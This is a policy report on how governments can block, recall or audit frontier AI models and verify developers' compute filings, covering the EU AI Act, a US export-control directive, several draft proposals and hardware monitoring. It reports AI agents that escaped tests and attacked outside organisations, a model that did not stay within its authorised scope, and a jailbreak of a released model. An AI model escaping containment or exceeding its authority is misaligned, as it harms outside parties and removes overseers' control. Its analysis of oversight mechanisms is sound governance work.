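Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice use criteria from their own safety frameworks to judge whether the risks they find are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it, for instance by adding safeguards, and assessed it again. The AI Office receives their reasoning in the Model Report and can dispute it.

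California and New York forbid large developers to release models that their own frameworks rule out, but neither state's law lets officials block a release. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is less than two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. South Korea's science ministry can order a company to correct its conduct, but the only penalty for disobeying is a small fine.

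State officials may not learn of a bad result before the model is on sale, because a worrying test score is rarely a reportable incident.

### The European Commission's powers

In the EU, the Commission can overrule the developer. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

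The Commission would normally begin by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying (Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024)). If that information is insufficient, the Commission can test the model under Article 92, as Mondaq explains.

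Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can hold talks with the developer first, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

Under the Act, the Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that refuses them, ignores a demand for information or obstructs an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company far ahead of its rivals might be willing to pay 3%, which is eleven days' turnover. For Kestrel, the invented start-up with annual revenue of $40 million, €15 million would be more than a third of that revenue.

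Oddly, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting safeguards but not before withdrawing it. If the Commission withdrew a model without testing it, the developer would probably argue in court that the withdrawal was disproportionate. Developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, according to the recital in Springlex. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before officials act, though officials can shorten this in an emergency.

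### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first requests in August, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

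On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. The Commission had found the information the companies volunteered inadequate, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but had not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

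Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, which a court might reject, the Commission could question a developer after an escape but could not enforce containment rules beforehand for a research model that nobody planned to sell.

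By late November, the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no evaluation, restriction or fine. He also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

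### The Fable 5 directive

The United States has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 its government took a model off the market faster than the EU's procedure would normally allow.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Citing national security authorities, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain the wide scope.

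Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, US officials, Britain's AISI and others had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

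Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. AISI's testers have found a way past every system they examined, which supports this argument. A workable standard would have to consider what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, because some jailbreak almost always exists. However, the account of the evidence comes entirely from the company under restriction.

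Anthropic announced on Tuesday 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review and a new safety fix (American Companies, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic Claude*). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*), so press reports of 18 days offline count only the time up to the announcement. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier under a separate government approval (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The fix suggests that Anthropic had something to repair, though with its two newest models offline, it had a strong reason to make whatever change officials wanted.

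Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. These controls can take effect within hours, but they regulate who receives a technology. They set no standard for how weak a model's safeguards must be to justify a recall, or how much those safeguards must improve before the recall ends.

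### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners, about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The request followed concerns from the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology (TechSpot). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one by one.

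OpenAI cited no legal order. It linked the request to Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, whose voluntary scheme did not yet exist (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could probably have refused. But it had just seen the government use export controls against a competitor, so the request may not have felt entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's tests put its model Sol below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still wanted a phased release, because tests cannot cover every way of using a model. It objected to long-term government control of access, arguing that such control keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems.

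The preview had no fixed end date. OpenAI expected to make the models generally available within weeks and planned to continue expert red teaming in the meantime. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify a test result that would end the restriction.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI voluntarily shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

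This is how red teaming should work, since the company found the problem and acted before any customer had the model. A developer can also act on evidence that officials have never seen. But a company that withheld a model voluntarily can later decide to release it, for example when a competitor releases something better. The decision also covered only public release, and a model that exceeds its authority can do damage inside the company.

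### Anthropic's draft bill

Two days before the Fable directive, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing. The company's policy framework from the same month would have let a government agency block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation officials ground unsafe aircraft (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

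The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress is much narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported on it on 17 October, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the conditions for blocking a model's release or use:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- The harm must exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured.
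- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

A judge would give the developer a fair hearing and make the government show its evidence, which Anthropic says the government did not do in June. The requirement that the harm be imminent is harder to defend. Suppose a model cuts the time a small group needs to make a biological weapon from five years to one. A judge might not call the harm imminent because it is still a year away. But waiting until it is imminent would be useless if the developer has already published the weights or the group already has the model's instructions.

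### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

1. Developers assess the risks before release, when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally. They also publish serious incidents.
2. The government or evaluators it has approved test and audit models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, an authority can block release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
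3. Independent evaluators inside the company get access similar to that of employees.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. An authority can block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not meet the standard for its level of ability.

The fifth principle would be easier to enforce than the draft bill. An official would only have to show that a model has a certain ability and that its developer lacks the matching safeguards, without predicting an imminent disaster. The waiting period, which does not depend on test results, is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

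Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this wait, with an exemption for safety and security research. It has also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. The National quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is too slow. Competitors are not required to do the same, and Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

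The essay and the draft bill also differ on state law. The bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations.

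### California's recommendations

The report that California published on 18 November proposes state powers that SB 53 does not provide. The Governor of California lists independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

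These are recommendations, but the law already provides some of the means to carry them out. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Hadfield, who proposed a national model registry in 2023, was one of the report's expert advisers.

The governor's announcement doesn't define an emergency or mention an appeal. The Legislature would have to settle both, because a power to shut down a model immediately with no standard for using it could repeat the problems of the Fable directive at the state level.

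| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's principles | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government authority | The state |
| Grounds | Imminent, very large harm from one of three sources | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | An emergency |
| What they can stop | Release or use | Release, training or internal use | A model already running, and recursive self-improvement above a cap |
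| State laws | Overrides some | Leaves states mostly free to go further | Would itself be state law |

### Critics of the proposals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan gives officials too much power. He objects, Freedom Bunker reports, that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the regulators who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. The Fable episode lends some support to his worry about regulators, and it is a good reason to require them to publish their reasons and to allow a quick appeal. His point about large companies is weaker, because the blocking powers would apply mainly to them.

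Others think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until there are comprehensive federal rules. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

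Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. This is a serious objection to treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker one to a power to block models that fail, since an official who has a working attack does not need to predict every other danger.

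Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted is the October draft, which lacks most of what the essay recommends. He would write a bill based on the essay and ask Anthropic to support it publicly, which seems a fair test of whether it will act.

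thezvi wants to know how audits would have any teeth. Leading companies already test their models, and he doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. A federal law is also far from certain. The new Congress will have a Democratic majority, but President Trump could veto a bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes.

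### One bad result under each scheme

Suppose Kestrel plans to release its model in the United States and Europe on 10 January 2028. At 9 a.m. on Monday 13 December 2027, its outside testers report a jailbreak that makes the release version give detailed help with a biological weapon. In the uplift study, 12 of 40 novices completed the harmless stand-in tasks with the model's help, compared with 4 of 40 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 5% of the time. Kestrel's managers add a filter, decide not to repeat the tests and keep the release date.

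An employee tells the AI Office the same day. If the Commission gives Kestrel two weeks to answer questions, takes 20 working days to test the model and allows ten working days for a reply, it could order a withdrawal on 7 February, four weeks after the release. That date makes no allowance for holidays. The Commission could move faster by treating the case as urgent. If nobody had told the AI Office, it might have learned of the result only from the Model Report on release day.

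The table assumes that the rules of December 2026 still apply and shows what each proposal would add.

| Scheme | Who could stop the release | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's own decision | Its managers | The same day |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, within the EU | About 7 February, or sooner if urgent |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Nobody directly, though the ministry can order Kestrel to meet its duties | No set time |
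| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, and the scheme covers only cyber | – |
| US export controls, used as in June 2026 | The Commerce Department, by cutting off foreign nationals | Within hours |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Some days after the evaluators' report, due by 9 a.m. on 16 December |
| Amodei's principles | A government authority | Before release, if the procedure is quick enough |
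| California's recommendations | The state | At once in an emergency |

Under Anthropic's draft, the case would depend on whether the harm was imminent. Kestrel's lawyers could argue that its new filter blocks the jailbreak, that the novices worked only on stand-in tasks, and that a real weapon would take many months. The government might well lose, even though few people would want Kestrel to release the model before testing the filter.

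A short hold would suit such a case better than an export directive or a trial over imminent catastrophe. An agency could stop a release for 14 days on its own authority if it gave written reasons and named the test the model had to pass. It would need a judge's approval to extend the hold. If the model brings in $580 million in its first year, as in the earlier example, two weeks of sales are worth about $22 million. The hold is worthwhile if it has at least a 1-in-45 chance of preventing $1 billion in damage.

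## Checking filings and finding those who do not file

Every compute-threshold regime relies on developers to count their own operations and report their own tests. The European Commission receives an estimated total. California and New York don't ask for one, so a company decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. A company can get this wrong by mistake, or it can deliberately leave operations out, hide a worrying test or file nothing.

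An official who doubts a filing knows which company to question. To find a company that never filed, the official needs records from another source, such as a chip seller, a cloud provider or an employee.

### A declared total against the chips

Suppose Larch, an invented developer, has not notified the Commission of its new model. When the Commission asks why, Larch declares a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. But its contract with a data centre shows that it had 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives:

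20,000 × (60 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is five times the declared total and four times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30%, which would cover a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25, so an honest error within that margin can't explain the gap. The official should still vary the assumptions before accusing anyone.

| Assumption about Larch's 20,000 chips | Total |
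|---|---|
| H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| H100s for 60 days at 20% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Older A100s for 60 days at 40% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Older A100s for 60 days at 25% | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| H100s at 40%, but only 12 days of training | 8.2 × 10^24 |

If the chips were H100s that trained the model for the full 60 days, utilisation must have been under 8%, which would be remarkably low. If they were A100s, the declared total is possible, so the official should check the invoice first.

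Larch may also have an innocent explanation. Its chips could have trained the model for 12 days and spent the other 48 serving customers or running exploratory experiments, which the guidelines leave out of the count. The calculation therefore doesn't prove a breach. The software that assigns work to the chips keeps a record of each job, so the official can ask for the records of those 48 days.

### Estimates from published details

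Larch's contract is private. Outsiders such as Epoch AI usually have to estimate a model's compute from what the developer publishes, for instance the number of parameters and training tokens. If the developer publishes neither, outsiders can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

These estimates are public, cost the authority nothing and cover foreign companies. They are least reliable for secretive developers, whom an official would most like to check. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* used Epoch's database to count the developers of large models, but cautioned that there could be more such developers because many models had no public estimate. Errors also multiply, so if an outsider's figures for parameters and tokens could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure behind an estimate of 2 × 10^25 could be anywhere from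 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25. Such an estimate is a reason to write to the company, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

Outside estimates also come too late for early notice, because outsiders can seldom estimate the compute of a model they don't know exists.

### Chip purchases and electricity

Chip makers' sales records show the most computation a company could have done with its own chips. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s take about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 1,000 H100s take about eight years. An authority with these records could therefore rule out most buyers and concentrate on a short list. The records can't show what the remaining buyers did with their chips. They also go out of date as owners resell chips or rent them out.

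Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts, and the local utility will know about a customer of that size. But serving a popular model also takes a lot of power, so a large electricity bill doesn't prove that the chips were used for training.

A duty to report large clusters gives the authority similar information without having to ask sellers or utilities. It has the same limit, and it still depends on the owner to report.

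### Cloud providers' reports

A cloud provider knows more about its customers' computing use than a chip seller does, because it meters that use for billing. The reports planned under Executive Order 14110, since revoked, covered only foreign customers, so they would not have exposed an American developer that failed to file.

Providers object to the cost, and customers object to the loss of privacy. The strength of both objections depends on how many customers the rule covers. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. Suppose providers had to report any customer who used at least a tenth of that, 7 million hours, within six months. A customer at that limit would have spent about $12.6 million, at $1.80 an hour. A small firm that rents eight chips around the clock uses only 35,000 hours in six months, half a percent of the limit. A company that carried out a 10^26-operation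 run in that period would have to split it among more than ten providers to avoid being reported.

The same rule for the EU's 10^25 threshold would start at about $1.3 million in rent. It would cover many ordinary businesses, and the privacy objection would be much stronger.

A provider's report could contain only the customer's verified name, its chip-hours and the largest number of chips it linked together. Providers already hold these figures, so the added cost should be modest. Requiring them to verify every customer's identity, even that of a student renting one chip for an afternoon, would cost far more and do little to help find large training runs. Even a short report shows when a company is training, which is a trade secret, so the authority would have to protect it as carefully as a developer's own notice.

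Customers might also move to providers in countries without the rule. A government acting alone would then lose the business and the information. This risk is the best argument for a high limit and for agreeing on it with other governments. Provider reports miss developers that own their data centres, so an authority also needs sales or cluster records.

### A search for missing filers

An authority could combine these records once a year. It would list every company that owned or rented enough chips to cross the threshold, add the developers of models with high outside estimates of training compute, and remove those that had filed. It could then require each remaining company to state in writing whether it had carried out a covered run.

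Most would truthfully answer no, perhaps because they use their chips to serve customers. The statement is still useful because a company that never filed is much less convincing when it says it misunderstood the law if it was asked directly. The American proposal of 2024 would not have asked this question of companies that had never filed.

### Training logs and chip records

Training logs give the most detailed evidence. They record how many tokens the model processed, when the run stopped and restarted, and how the loss changed. An inspector can use them to recalculate the compute and check that the logged jobs account for all the chip-hours billed. A developer could forge the logs, but the forgeries would have to match bills and power records that other companies hold.

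Inspectors can check test results by asking for the original records and repeating a sample of the tests. They also need proof that the developer tested the version it released. A fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would provide this.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed building such fingerprints into the chips themselves. In outline, his scheme works like this:

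1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, in a form the owner can't change.
2. The developer keeps its training data, settings and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors read the stored fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which training run produced them.
4. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run on computers they trust, to confirm that the developer's account is true.
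5. Governments track who owns the chips, so that none escape inspection.

The sample can be small because a large run uses many chips. If a hidden run used 5% of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 59 chips would include at least one used in the run with 95% probability. If it used 25%, a sample of 11 would be enough.

Shavit's scheme works only if chipmakers are willing to build chips that keep these records and owners can't tamper with the chips. By 2026 researchers had made progress on parts of the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a protected area inside a chip could eventually prove that a run stayed below a threshold, or that a particular safety test gave a particular result, without revealing the weights. But it cites an assessment that such detailed checks are not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data. Attackers can also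 extract secrets from a protected area by measuring its power use or timing.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviews mathematical proofs that a computer did the work its owner claims. Its measurements of training cover only small examples, and it lists seven open problems to solve before the method is practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster. These records would give inspectors raw evidence about declared machines, but the paper explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared machines to others.

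Electric current may be a simpler signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew while idle or answering users, then tested whether software could detect training that the operator hid among this ordinary work. The software detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 60 chips would give about 160 false alarms a day, so a real system would need a lower rate.

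The method can also fail if the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the reference recording. Kimpson found that the monitor can then miss later training without any sign of trouble. The monitor also detects only whether training is happening, whereas compute-threshold laws permit training and depend on how much of it took place. Current monitoring would therefore suit a data centre whose owner claims to do no training. For a developer that admits to training, bills and logs are more useful for now.

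### Runs spread over several sites or countries

A developer can divide one run among several data centres. The run's total compute stays the same, so a threshold based on the run still applies, but the developer can avoid a rule based on the size of a single site. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points to methods such as Google's DiPaCo, which train a model on machines with slower connections between them. Executive Order 14110 applied its speed threshold only to machines in one data centre. Four linked sites, each with 30% of the reportable speed, would together have exceeded the threshold, but none would have had to report.

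California's vetoed SB 1047 kept the order's speed figures but dropped the single-site condition. Its network-speed condition would still have excluded sites joined by slow connections. A better definition would include all machines that help train the same model, wherever they are and however fast their connections. The developer may be the only one who knows all the machines involved, so its filing should name each site and the company that runs it.

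A developer can still have a duty to file if its sites are in different countries, because the EU's rules apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained, and the American proposal covered foreign branches of American companies. Getting evidence is harder, since an official in Brussels can't simply demand a power bill from a utility on another continent. The practical remedy is to require the developer to keep the bills and logs from every site and produce them on request. Governments could also agree to share provider reports, though this would take longer.

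### Gaps in the definition

Some developers can stay outside a law without lying because it doesn't count everything that made their model capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* examines four such gaps in the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, and proposes wording to close each.

| What the developer does | Why the law may miss it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
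| Trains an existing model further | The added compute may not count | Count it once all additions together exceed 15% of the original |
| Enlarges a trained model with new parameters | The larger model needs 20% to 76% less compute than one trained from scratch | Count both stages, and lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25 for such models |
| Trains a model with the help of an older one, as in distillation | The older model's compute may not count | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
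| Uses more compute for each answer | Inference is outside the count | Add the training compute that would have given the same improvement |

The 15% rule spares small users, whose fine-tuning takes far less compute than the threshold. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models, far too many for an authority to track. Adding up the compute used for all modifications prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by splitting a large modification into small steps. The paper also suggests a filing when the total passes 15%, modelled on the EU's two-week notice.

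In Europe, developers can no longer hide the compute used in an earlier training stage by enlarging the model, because the Commission's guidelines count it. The guidelines don't adjust for the compute this method saves, and an adjustment would be hard to apply fairly because the saving ranges from 20% to 76%.

Distillation is harder to police because the older model may never leave the company. Harned describes a developer that trains a large teacher model, never sells it in the EU, and uses it to produce a smaller model below the threshold. He notes that the Commission could still designate the smaller model because of its abilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* concedes that catching an unreleased teacher depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports. A filing should therefore list every model that contributed to the new one, released or not. Inspectors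 could then compare the list with the training logs, and an omission would count as a false statement.

The least convincing remedy is to count extra inference compute toward the threshold. By the paper's estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26 if its developer ran it that way. But customers often choose how much compute to use per answer after the developer has filed. According to the paper, enforcement would also be difficult for mathematics and coding, where the possible savings are larger and hundreds of smaller models could be affected. A legislature would do better to require tests at the highest inference setting the developer offers.

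Harned adds a case in which there is no new training run to count. Researchers combined six openly available language models, each below the American threshold, and the combined system outperformed GPT-4o on one benchmark. A rule that covers the whole company, or the abilities of the finished system, would handle this case better, because no change to how compute is counted handles it well.

### Employees who report

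Employees can report training runs that regulators have no chip records for, such as the training of an unreleased teacher model. They can also explain why a reported number is wrong, which regulators can't learn from a power bill. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Moses (2026) considers this protection relatively good in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a personal survey of the state's laws, but thinks outside evaluation needs improvement more urgently because developers write most of the required disclosures themselves.

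Any whistleblower law should clearly cover reports of missing and false filings as well as dangers, because an employee may know that a compute total is wrong without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Even with such a law, an authority can't rely on whistleblowers, because few people may know the full total, and those who do often own shares in the company. Tips are best used to decide whose logs to inspect.

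### California's rules for auditors

An independent auditor can examine bills, logs and test records together, before anyone suspects a problem. In September 2026 California enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, about who may do this work.

AB 1405 creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law unless they have registered. The entry requirements are light. Under the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, the laws it works under, a short description of its services and its standard procedure. It doesn't have to pass an examination. The rules on independence are stricter:

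- An auditor must have no financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, apart from reasonable pay for the audit.
- It may not audit its own work.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with real responsibility for the matter under audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

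An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text lets them apply for a job there the day after the audit ends, which weakens the rule considerably. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's standards instead of this list.

Auditors must disclose any gaps in the evidence or access they received, keep their records for ten years, and let their employees report misconduct without retaliation. But AB 1405 doesn't require them to give the report to anyone except the company they audited. If an auditor found that Larch had undercounted its compute, the state might never find out.

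SB 813 adds a higher, optional status for auditors, the independent verification organisation, which the state's Government Operations Agency will grant to those that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must be free of the companies' control, and they report to the agency and the Legislature each year on their methods and funding.

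Governor Newsom has since shortened the timetable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027.

Neither law makes a developer undergo an audit. AB 1405 imposes duties only on auditors, and SB 813 expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing an earlier version of AB 1405, said the register would identify reliable auditors in case a later law required audits. SB 813 does give companies a mild incentive to be audited. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor.

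Other states go further. Illinois will require audits, and a bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026).

Compulsory audits would still need a sound source of funding. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. The analysis also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. An auditor that depends on such gifts may find it harder to ask for more time or publish a damaging result, though neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong. A state could instead charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself.

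Newsom's order also asked for advice on mandatory verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. A legislature that acts on the advice should add compute totals, which were not on the list, because a company that wrongly believes it is below 10^26 operations will have produced none of those documents for an auditor to verify.
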